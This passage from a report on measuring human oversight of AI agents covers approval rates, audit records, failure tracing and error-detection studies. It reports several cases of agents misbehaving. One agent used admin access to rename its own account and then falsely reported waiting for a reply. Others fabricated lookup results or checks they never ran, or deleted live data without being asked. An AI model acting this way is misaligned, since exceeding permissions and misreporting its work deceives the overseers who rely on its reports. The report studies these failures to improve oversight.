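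Part of the method still works with agents. If researchers know which of the agent's decisions were wrong, they can count how many wrong decisions the operator accepted and how many right ones the operator rejected, even without an initial judgement from the operator. But without that judgement, they can't tell whether the operator would have got a particular case right alone. A comparison group that does the same work without the agent can only show how often people get cases right on average.

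### An experiment with an agent that plans and acts

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people judge an agent more accurately if they take part in its work. The agent, which ran on GPT-3.5, wrote a plan and then carried it out one action at a time in a simulated environment. The 248 participants each worked through six everyday tasks. The plans were flawed for three tasks (exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a television repair) and sound for the other three (setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan).

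He and colleagues divided the participants into four groups of about 60. One group watched the agent plan and act on its own. Another could edit the plan before the agent carried it out. A third couldn't edit the plan but checked each action and could approve it, send feedback or specify a different one. The fourth could do both. For each task, participants said whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome, and later whether they trusted the execution. He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated if a participant trusted good work or distrusted bad work.

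Taking part made no overall difference to calibration. For plans, the average was 50% or 51% in every group. Like overall accuracy, this average hides a large imbalance: 3% to 27% of judgements were calibrated on the three tasks with flawed plans, compared with 75% to 97% on the tasks with sound plans. People trusted most plans, whether sound or flawed. Half the original plans were sound, so someone who trusted all of them would have scored 50%.

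The scores for plans are also weak because participants answered a question about the outcome, but He and colleagues marked their answers against the quality of the plan. The credit card plan had flaws, yet the agent working alone completed the task correctly 78% of the time. The plan for the Japan trip was perfect, but the agent working alone got the trip right only 6% of the time and often failed because it picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. A participant who trusted the first plan and distrusted the second would have received no credit for either answer, even though both were sensible predictions of the outcome.

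The scores for execution are more convincing, because He and colleagues marked them against the actual results. These scores also barely differed, ranging from 64% to 66% across the four groups. So the main conclusion still holds that, in this experiment, taking part didn't help people recognise whether the agent had done the job properly.

The agent completed 54% of tasks correctly on its own and 56% when people took part in both stages, which is not a significant difference. Whether people helped depended on what was wrong. The currency plan combined two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed one. Nobody succeeded without editing the plan, and 10% to 13% succeeded when they could edit it. Checking each action raised success on the Japan trip from between 3% and 6% to between 22% and 23%. But people also damaged work that had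 been fine. Groups that could edit the sound alarm plan succeeded 75% to 82% of the time, compared with 89% to 95% for groups that could not.

Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 edited at least one, and 114 of the 124 who could change actions did so. Yet the average quality of the plans fell slightly, from 3.8 out of 5 to between 3.6 and 3.7. Counting edits would therefore have been a poor way to measure careful oversight. Taking part also increased people's mental workload and lowered their confidence.

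GPT-3.5 was already an old model when the study appeared, and current agents would make far fewer of these mistakes. The participants were also online workers handling imaginary money, with a bonus of £0.05 for each good plan and each correct result. For both reasons, the success rates are limited evidence about agents today. People's tendency to trust a tidy, plausible plan is more likely to persist, since better models write more plausible plans, but testing this would require repeating the experiment with a current agent.

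### What companies can count in real use

Once an agent is in everyday use, nobody has a list of right answers to check its actions against. Companies can still measure how often operators approve actions or interrupt the agent, how long they take to approve, and how much the agent does without approval.

The best-known figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the source of the earlier finding that experienced users approve fewer steps individually. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. According to The Decoder, that share passed 40% after roughly 750 sessions. This is a good measure of how much people delegate, but it doesn't show whether they were watching while the agent worked, or whether the agent was reliable enough to run without approval.

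The share of unapproved work also depends on the product's settings. Claude Code's original default was to ask for approval of each action, so some of the increase may come from people changing a setting that never suited them. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. In August, Anthropic began replacing manual approval with an automated check as the default for new sessions on several plans. That change must have made unapproved actions more common, even if no operator changed their mind about the agent.

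Harder work doesn't necessarily get closer supervision. Anthropic also studied its API, which other companies use to build on its models. People were involved in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on very complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical in long tasks, and that experienced users may take on more of the complex ones. An Anthropic model classified the actions with limited information about how customers had set up their agents, so it could have missed some human checks.

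#### Interruptions

In the same study, new users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Anthropic attributes the difference to new users checking each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It interprets the higher rate as a sign of active monitoring.

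That is plausible, but some of the increase may come from the way Anthropic counts interruptions. It counts one when an experienced user who has turned off permission prompts stops an action halfway through, but not when a new user rejects the same action at a prompt. The two users could be equally watchful. The experienced group is also unusual. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results in February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by then was using the agent several times a day.

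Experience doesn't guarantee good judgement either. In a study by He and colleagues, people who reported more experience with automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the agent's results were right (rank correlation −0.20). The relationship is weak, and experience with assistants in general isn't the same as hundreds of sessions with one agent. But the result is a reason to check whether experienced users interrupt at the right moments before treating their interruptions as skilled oversight.

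A low interruption rate is just as hard to interpret. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, so some people may not have needed to step in. Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is better evidence than an interruption rate alone because it suggests that people intervened less as the agent improved. However, the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention average covers all sessions, so the figures can't show whether people stopped intervening in the cases where the agent had become reliable.

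#### Approvals

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 30 of them harmful. A careful operator who rejects exactly those 30 has an approval rate of 97%, the same as among Claude Code's users. A careless operator who rejects 3% of requests at random has the same rate but approves about 29 of the harmful ones. The approval rate alone can't distinguish these operators because it combines three unknown quantities: how many requests are harmful, how many of those the operator approves, and how many of the harmless ones the operator approves.

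In February, Anthropic described the growth in automatic approval as a steady accumulation of trust, but in August it suggested that many users were approving prompts by reflex. Both explanations could be true, even of the same person. Anthropic reports that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week, so a sensible operator might skim routine requests to save attention for unusual ones. The approval rate would look the same whether or not they noticed the unusual ones.

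A very short approval time can be evidence that an operator didn't read the whole request. At a normal reading speed of about four words a second, a 120-word request takes 30 seconds to read. Someone who approves it after two seconds hasn't read it all, though an expert may recognise a familiar command at a glance. Long times are less useful, because an operator who takes five minutes may have studied the request or been away from the screen. Anthropic's August figures don't include approval times, which would have been a useful test of its claim about reflexes.

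Planted errors give stronger evidence. Testers in the Anthropic experiment described earlier refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and at that rate about 26 of the 30 harmful requests in the example would get through. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, so most of them must have been recognisably dangerous. The comparison is incomplete because it covers only dangerous commands, and a check that blocked every command would score 100% even though it made the agent useless.

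Companies can also examine what happened after people approved an agent's actions. Anthropic studied sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and a language model graded the harm, so the gap may partly reflect different users and different work. The 6.3% covers only flagged sessions, so it can't tell us how often approval fails overall, but it shows that manual approval sometimes lets serious harm through in real use.

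## What record an agent must leave, and whether a failure can be traced in it

When an operator approves a harmful action, the log shows who approved it but not why the agent proposed it. Someone has to work back through the trace to find out, and can do so only if the trace contains enough detail.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent's messages would have misled anyone who relied on them. The agent, working in a simulated software company, had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. It had administrator access to the company chat. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A manager who read only those reports might have blamed Alex Turner for the delay.

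### What the record should contain

To work out what happened in a run like this, an auditor needs several kinds of information:

| Item in the record | What an auditor can find out from it |
|---|---|
| Instructions and permissions | What the agent had to do, and whether it was allowed to rename accounts |
| Data the agent saw | Whether it had the right information when it made a choice |
| Versions of the model, prompts, tools and settings | Whether something changed before the failure, and whether anyone can run the same agent again |
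| Plan and later changes to it | Whether the mistake was in the plan or in carrying it out |
| Tool calls, with arguments and results | What the agent did and what came back |
| Approvals | Who agreed to which action, and what they saw at the time |
| Changes to outside systems | What is still wrong and needs repair |
| Errors and messages from the harness | Whether the agent or the software around it produced an answer |

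A tool is a program the agent can call, such as a database query, and its arguments are the values the agent passes to it. The harness is the software around the model. It assembles the model's input, carries out its tool calls and controls when the agent stops.

Some of these items are easy to record badly. A link to a web page doesn't preserve what the agent saw, because the page may change. An approval is hard to judge later unless the record includes the text the operator read, because the operator may have seen only a summary that omitted a risky command. An entry showing that the agent requested a payment doesn't prove that the bank made the payment.

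Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much a record of an agent's inputs helps an auditor trace a failure. They recorded 220 failed runs from three agent systems, using a program that copied everything passing between each agent and its language model. They had another agent search each record for the step where the run went wrong. It found the right step in 30% of runs with the full record, 19% without the inputs, and 17% when the description of the system and its settings was also removed. Its accuracy in identifying which agent or component was responsible depended less on this information, falling from 66% to 54%.

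### Completeness, integrity and faithfulness

A record is complete if it contains everything an auditor needs. It has integrity if nobody has altered or deleted an entry since the program wrote it, and it is faithful if its contents match what happened. A record can have any of these qualities without the others. If the agent that prepares a firm's monthly sales figures saves the total but not the rows it dropped, its record is incomplete. If an engineer later deletes an entry, the record loses its integrity. If the agent writes "checked all 12 files" after opening nine, the record is unfaithful, even if it is otherwise complete and nobody has altered it.

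Integrity is the easiest of these to secure. A program can give each entry a hash, a short code computed from that entry and the previous hash. Changing an old entry then breaks the match with every later one. Someone also has to keep a copy of the latest hash out of reach of the agent and its engineers, since they could otherwise recompute the whole chain. But Wang and colleagues point out that an intact item in an agent's memory can still be wrong. If an agent recorded "checked all 12 files" without checking them all, the hashes would still match.

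Completeness is harder because nobody knows in advance which details will matter. Saving everything the agent sees takes storage space and may mean keeping extra copies of customers' personal data. It helps if a separate program writes the record, as in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, because an agent that keeps its own log can leave things out.

Faithfulness is the hardest requirement for a record to meet, especially for the agent's stated reasoning, which may not match what produced its actions. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues showed models a series of multiple-choice questions whose right answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most capable models increasingly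 solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves auditors less of it to check.

Stated reasoning is still worth saving because it can show auditors what to check. If an agent writes that it will drop rows with no date, an auditor can compare the number of rows before and after. The row counts are much better evidence than the agent's statement because they come from the database rather than the agent.

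### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot when a system may pose a risk and monitor its operation once in use. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must cover when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. For other systems, the article doesn't specify whether the log must include plans, tool calls or stated reasoning.

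Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system. An overseer would need much of the information in the table above to do these things with an agent, so Article 14 may in practice require a fuller record than Article 12 does.

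As passed in 2024, the Act applied both articles to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to those built into regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Companies should check the current text of the Act before relying on the 2024 dates.

### Predicting the agent's choice from its record

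Lumbroso proposes a way to test whether an agent's recorded reason influenced its choice. If it did, changing the facts behind that reason should sometimes change the choice. A useful record therefore states the options, the recommendation, the reasons for it, how confident the agent is, and what would change the recommendation.

Lumbroso's example is a record of a decision about how users of a phone app stay logged in. The preferred option is short-lived digital passes that the app keeps renewing, because they suit phone apps. The main alternative is to have the company's server check a central list at every request. According to the record, the alternative would be the better choice if security reviewers insisted that cancelling a login take effect on the next request, or if the company replaced the phone app with a website.

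In the test, someone who took no part in the work first reads the record and predicts what the agent would choose if a particular fact were different. They should predict a switch if the security reviewers make their demand, and no switch if the app gets a new colour scheme. The researcher then gives the same version of the model the original task twice, once unchanged and once with the altered fact, without showing it the record. If its choices differ, the altered fact may be the reason.

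| | Agent changes its choice | Agent keeps its choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Record predicts a change** | Prediction confirmed | The stated condition may be invented, or the model may have been right to ignore it |
| **Record predicts no change** | The agent may have had an unrecorded reason, or its choice may vary at random | Prediction confirmed |

A model's answers can vary substantially by chance. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, ran one model twice on 432 arithmetic questions under identical conditions, and 8% of its answers switched between right and wrong. A researcher should therefore run each version of the task several times before attributing a failed prediction to the record.

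The test also needs a comparison group of readers who see only the task and the finished work. If a reader with the record correctly predicts the agent's choice in 16 of 20 altered cases, and a reader without it gets 15 right, the record has added very little. Lumbroso acknowledges that nobody has run the test, with or without this comparison. Even a perfect score would show only that readers can predict the agent's choices from the record, not that those choices are good.

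Some evidence suggests that records often leave out the most important part, which is what would reverse a decision. Lumbroso checked ten entries from real use that were supposed to state this, and all ten instead gave the consequences of being wrong, such as a week of extra work. A reader can't use those to predict when the agent would choose differently, though the reasons elsewhere in the record may still help.

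### Checking automatic labels against the trace

Few people have time to read every trace, so developers use programs called detectors to label them, for example as "checked its work" or "passed on an error". Adeniji and colleagues tested whether such labels match what the traces show. They gave agents arithmetic word problems and a calculator that returned a wrong result 15% of the time. The researchers recorded both the true result and the one the calculator returned, so they could see which one the agent used.

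In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3. The agent carried on with 6, without repeating the calculation or mentioning the discrepancy, and got the right answer. Adeniji and colleagues call this a silent override. The detector counted only repeated calculations as checks, so it reported that the agent hadn't checked the result. In larger tests of eight models, silent overrides made up between 10% and 85% of the wrong results for which the trace showed what the agent did next.

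One of the researchers also reviewed a selection of traces by hand. The reviewer and the checking detector agreed on 67 of 81 traces, or 83%, but this figure is misleading because checks were rare. The reviewer found one in only 6 traces, while the detector reported one in 16. If both had assigned those numbers of labels at random, they would still have agreed about 76% of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

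κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.83 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 0.29

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A detector that always answered "no check" would have agreed with the reviewer on 75 of the 81 traces, more than the real detector did. In 12 of the 14 disagreements, the real detector had wrongly counted a repeated calculation as a check, for example when the agent was stuck in a loop.

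But people didn't do much better. Two annotators read 40 randomly chosen traces without seeing any existing labels, and their kappa with each other was also 0.29. So part of the problem is that "checking" is vague. A label would be easier to interpret if it included what the detector had looked for, such as "repeated the same calculation", and a link to the relevant steps.

In a second experiment, agents had to look up the energies of molecules, which they couldn't work out themselves, and the lookup tool sometimes returned a wrong value. The agents used the wrong value in 681 of the 702 cases where the trace showed what they did next. Better labels can't solve this problem. In ordinary use, even with a complete, intact and faithful record of such a run, a reader would need an independent source to know that the value was wrong.

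### Where errors enter and who notices

Wang and colleagues used traces to study how failures develop. They filled in an "episode record" for each failed run. It begins with the origin, the earliest fault whose effects reached the final failure. In the Alex Turner run, this was the decision to rename an account instead of searching the staff directory. The record then follows how the error spread. The agent messaged the wrong person, came to believe that it had asked Alex Turner, and kept acting on that belief. The next part covers any evidence against the error and what the agent did with it. Two of the agent's observations showed that something was wrong, but nobody flagged a problem or responded. The record also includes the symptom, which in this run was the 81 turns of waiting. Finally, it lists controls that might have caught the error, which here could include a ban on editing user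 accounts.

They applied this method to 95 failed runs, mostly attempts to answer research questions with teams of agents. A separate instance of Anthropic's language model, Claude, annotated the runs. It read each trace in full and filled in 38 fields, citing a specific step wherever a field required one.

The median error began 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap between an error's origin and its symptom was 67% of the run's length. In 42% of runs, the agent had adequate information but made a wrong decision. In another 26%, it made something up, such as a lookup result or a check it had never performed.

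In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure became visible. In 88% of those 68, no agent acted on the evidence. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Someone flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, but the response never fully removed the error. The agents typically made a new plan based on the same false belief, so restoring an earlier state would often not have helped.

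These figures benefit from hindsight, because Claude knew that every run had failed, which makes contradictions easier to spot. Wang and colleagues also didn't examine successful runs, which may contain plenty of ignored contradictions too, so an alarm that went off at every contradiction might produce many false alarms. They compared the origins Claude identified with an existing set of human labels, but they have not yet compared its annotations with a person's on the same fields.

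#### Comparison with human labels

Those labels come from Who&When, the best-known collection of failed agent runs. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) assembled 184 failed runs and asked three experts to find the "decisive error" in each, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The experts spent 84 hours on this, or about 27 minutes per run. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first judgements and settled these by discussion. They did not rerun the agents to test whether correcting the error would have led to success.

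Claude annotated 88 Who&When runs, and the step it marked as the origin of the failure matched the experts' decisive step in 40 of them. Claude's step was earlier in 37 runs and later in 11. When it was earlier, the wrong assumption was usually already in the agents' plan or list of facts, and the experts had marked the step where an agent acted on it. If correcting the plan would have made the run succeed, the plan was the decisive error by Zhang and colleagues' definition, and the experts missed it. Someone would have to correct each step and rerun the agents to find out who was right.

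The answer also depends on whose job it was to catch the mistake. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, assigned to verify facts, lets it through. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the first agent made the decisive error. Chen and colleagues would blame the second, because the run was still recoverable until the verifier missed the invented fact. A company that wants to improve its agents should probably look at both.

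#### Answers that no agent produced

Wang and colleagues also found failures that labels of this kind can't represent. Who&When includes 58 runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents led by an "orchestrator" that assigns the work. In 26 of them, the orchestrator crashed because the model provider's content filter blocked one of its requests. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. They found this by searching the text of the raw traces, so the finding doesn't depend on Claude's judgement.

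The experts blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25 runs, most often the one that browses the web. The blamed agent may have made a serious mistake before the crash, but the team might have recovered if the run hadn't crashed. An engineer who saw only the experts' labels would try to improve the browsing agent and would not learn that the content filter was stopping almost half of the runs.

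### How often a program finds the right step

Because experts need so long to read a trace, researchers have tried to automate fault tracing. In 2025, the best of Zhang and colleagues' methods found the responsible agent in 53.5% of the Who&When runs, and the best step accuracy was only 14.2%. Results have improved a lot since then, but they vary widely between collections:

| Collection of failed runs | Average steps per run | Exact step found | Tested by |
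|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, first results | 9 or 52 | 14% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Who&When, with correct answers supplied | 9 or 52 | 45–47% | Luo and colleagues |
| Who&When, without correct answers | 9 or 52 | 47% | Guo and colleagues |
| LongRCA | 156 | 22–24% | Luo and colleagues |
| TraceElephant | 27 | 27% | Duan and colleagues |
| Who&When Pro, with planted errors | 6 | 91% | Duan and colleagues |

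(Who&When has two parts, one with short runs and one with long ones.)

*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final answer and works backwards. It follows handovers between agents and repeated pieces of text, such as an unusual number, to select the steps that helped produce the answer. A language model then reads those steps in detail and the rest in outline. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the method found the agent responsible for the failure in 69.6% of the Who&When runs and the exact step in 46.2%.

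The model also received the correct answer to each task, which makes mistakes easier to spot, but auditors rarely have that answer. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) did just as well without the answer by checking how each agent used what it received from others. In one run, a program correctly reported that the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart were Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error ended up in the final answer. Tracing the final answer back would lead through both steps, but only comparing them shows where the mistake began. *BLADE* found the exact step where the mistake began in 31% of the long runs and 54% of the short ones, or 47% overall. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) got similar results, 33% and 50%, with the much older GPT-4o.

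A better model may not make failures much easier to trace. Luo and colleagues' method was no more accurate with Claude Sonnet 5.5 than with GLM-5.3-Flash, a lighter model. Part of the difficulty may lie in the Who&When collection. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers can't reliably identify the fault in at least 21% of its runs, because the traces contain only the agents' outputs. Some of the human labels are also open to dispute, so a method could be right and still be marked wrong.

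The program in *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 91% of planted errors, but this figure greatly overstates how well it traces failures. *ReCast* (2026) reports that Who&When Pro was built by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the run only if it then failed. This shows for certain which step caused the failure, but the inserted text may differ from the text around it in ways unrelated to the mistake. The program still found 87% of the planted errors when the words that carried the content were hidden, which suggests that it partly recognised signs of the planting. On agent systems that it hadn't seen in training, it found 49%, no better than always choosing the last step. On the naturally occurring failures in TraceElephant (Chen and colleagues), it found 27%.

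For now, these programs are more useful for suggesting where to look than for assigning blame. On another collection of natural failures, with about nine steps per run, Duan and colleagues' program put the right step among its top three suggestions 78% of the time, compared with 35% for random choice. An engineer might save time by starting with those three. But on the long runs in LongRCA, there was a suggestion within five steps of the right one only about a third of the time. Luo and colleagues add that nobody has yet shown that their method's findings help to repair an agent. Showing this would require correcting the suspected step and running the task again.

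## Testing whether people can find an agent's errors

An operator reviewing an agent's finished work first has to judge whether anything went wrong, and usually nothing did. Fault tracing doesn't involve this judgment, because it starts with a run already known to have failed. Researchers test the judgment with seeded errors. They insert mistakes into some of an agent's results, or choose real runs they know ended badly, then mix these with good results and ask people which they would reject.

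### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 results, of which 20 are wrong:

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer accepts it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result | 12 (hits) | 8 (misses) | 20 |
| Right result | 8 (false alarms) | 72 | 80 |

The hit rate is 12/20, or 0.60, and the false-alarm rate is 8/80, or 0.10. A study needs both, because someone who flags everything has a perfect hit rate.

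Signal detection theory combines the two. It assumes that each result arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer, who flags it if the suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong results arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap, since some wrong results look fine and some right ones look odd. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in each group, the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is

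*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate).

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so *z*(0.60) is 0.25 and *z*(0.10) is −1.28. The reviewer's *d′*, or sensitivity, is therefore about 1.53. Someone who can't tell wrong results from right ones has a *d′* of 0.

The position of the threshold is

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)],

which is 0.51 in this case. A positive value means that the reviewer is reluctant to flag results. With a lower threshold and the same sensitivity, the reviewer could catch 16 of the 20 errors, but would also flag about 20 of the 80 right results. Telling people to be more suspicious may only move the threshold. A better display or better training should raise *d′*, so that people catch more errors without raising more false alarms.

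*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies these formulas to tests of how well people use AI. It recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors, so that the test doesn't reward mere suspicion. It also covers tests with few errors, which often produce rates of exactly 0 or 1, for which *z* is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, so a reviewer who catches all four planted errors gets a hit rate of 4.5/5, or 0.90.

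A low *d′* can result from the review conditions as well as from the reviewer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats monitoring as signal detection, lists badly designed interfaces, too little viewing time, and a lack of attention, motivation or training among the obstacles.

#### Where the threshold should be

The best threshold depends on how common errors are and what each mistake costs. In theory, a reviewer should flag a result if its appearance is at least β times as likely for a wrong result as for a right one, where

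β = (right results / wrong results) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

Suppose that a miss costs $500 and a false alarm $20, as with the invoices earlier. With 80 right results and 20 wrong ones, β is 4 × 0.04, or 0.16. The reviewer should then flag about 98% of the wrong results and 67% of the right ones, which would cut the cost of mistakes from $4,160 to about $1,300. If only 2% of results were wrong, β would be 1.96, and the reviewer should flag about 63% of the wrong results and 11% of the right ones, almost exactly as they do now. Whether it is sensible to miss 40% of errors therefore depends partly on how common errors are.

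### Why percent correct misleads when errors are rare

The reviewer judged 84 of the 100 results correctly, and someone who accepted everything without looking would have scored 80. When errors are rarer, the reviewer can score lower on percent correct than someone who checks nothing. If only 20 of 1,000 results are wrong, a reviewer with the same hit and false-alarm rates catches 12 errors and wrongly flags 98 correct results, which gives a score of 89.4%, while accepting everything scores 98%.

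The reviewer's flags also become less useful, even though the reviewer's sensitivity hasn't changed. In the batch of 100, 60% of the flagged results are wrong, but in the batch of 1,000 only 11% are, so anyone who follows up those flags will mostly be wasting their time.

People are also more likely to miss something when it is rare. In an experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching images for a target missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could still tell them from other objects about as well, but their threshold for reporting one rose by an average of 1.80 standard deviations. Small studies found the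 largest shifts, so the true average may be lower.

The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Operators rarely get such feedback about silent errors, so their thresholds may rise less. Reading a trace also differs from searching an image. But the finding matters for seeded-error studies of AI, which often make a third or more of the results wrong, because people may well catch a smaller share of errors in everyday work, where errors are rarer.

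Two experiments from July 2026 show why researchers should report false alarms. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a program's output breaks a stated rule. Language models had written the rules, and half of them were wrong. One function returned the items two lists shared, and its wrong rule rejected some correct answers when an item appeared twice in a list. The programmers recognised 49% of the wrong rules and 74% of the right ones, so their false-alarm rate was 26% and their *d′* was only about 0.62. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 for both wrong and right rules.

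In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors, a smaller share than the programmers did, but disputed only 10% of the correct ratings. Overall, they distinguished wrong ratings from correct ones better than the programmers did (*d′* of about 1.13), though on a different task. But they often didn't act on the errors they noticed. They revised their own ratings in 21% of the cases with a planted error and 17% of the cases where the AI was right.

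### Three studies of a web agent's trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether people could find errors made by Magentic-UI, the web-browsing agent described earlier. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some familiarity with agents.

In the first study, people ran three tasks at once with the ordinary trace, which lists every action and includes summaries and screenshots. The person and agent together failed in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the log showed three items added to the cart. Only two had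 been added, but the participant believed the log.

In some of these failures, people had doubts but let the result stand. One person saw that the agent wasn't on the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it". Another noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that this was probably good enough.

#### Three ways to summarise a run

Participants had found the trace long and repetitive, so the second study tried three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's steps as boxes and arrows. A citation summary justified the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements that the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made. People looked at finished runs and judged whether the answers were correct:

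| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The differences are less impressive than they look because they are based on few judgements. On wrong answers, people made 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23 with the three summaries, and on right answers they made only 12 judgements per summary. Each summary also came with its own tasks, so the errors may have been easier to find in the specification's tasks. People took over two minutes longer per answer with the specification.

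Accounting for false alarms changes the comparison between the flowchart and the citation summary. A rough calculation with the small-sample correction gives a *d′* of about 0.9 for both, compared with 2.1 for the specification. The citation summary may have made people more willing to reject answers without helping them tell which ones were wrong.

People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One noted that the agent had started well by visiting the right website and its staff directory. A flowchart makes this mistake easy because it shows a sensible sequence of steps but not how badly the agent carried one of them out.

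#### The final interface

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the specification to the full trace and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new people judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers in each set were wrong. This time the researchers balanced the tasks so that both interfaces were tested on the same ones.

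| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The effect size is the difference measured in standard deviations, adjusted for the small sample. People found errors 41 seconds faster with the new interface, but the interval for that difference includes zero. Misplaced confidence also rose, with an interval that only just excludes zero.

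People made 37 correct judgements with the new interface and 35 with the ordinary trace. The averages in the paper imply that they caught no more errors with the new interface, since they recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each. The whole gain came from rejecting fewer right answers, none with the new interface compared with two with the ordinary trace.

The study was too small to settle whether the interface helps. Even if all the judgements were independent, 13 hits out of 24 would be compatible with a true hit rate from about 35% to 72%. A study would need roughly 300 judgements of wrong answers per interface to have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 54% to 65%.

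The green ticks may have caused some of the extra confidence. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand but followed the agent's own account, so requirements wrongly recorded as met in the trace also got ticks. Many participants also used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

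### Silent defects in code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared visible errors with errors that people had to look for. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one with a silent defect and one that visibly failed. Participants could submit code only after it passed automatic checks, which they knew covered only basic functions. The code with silent defects passed these checks.

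One task was to total the charges owed by gym members. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily expose this error. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

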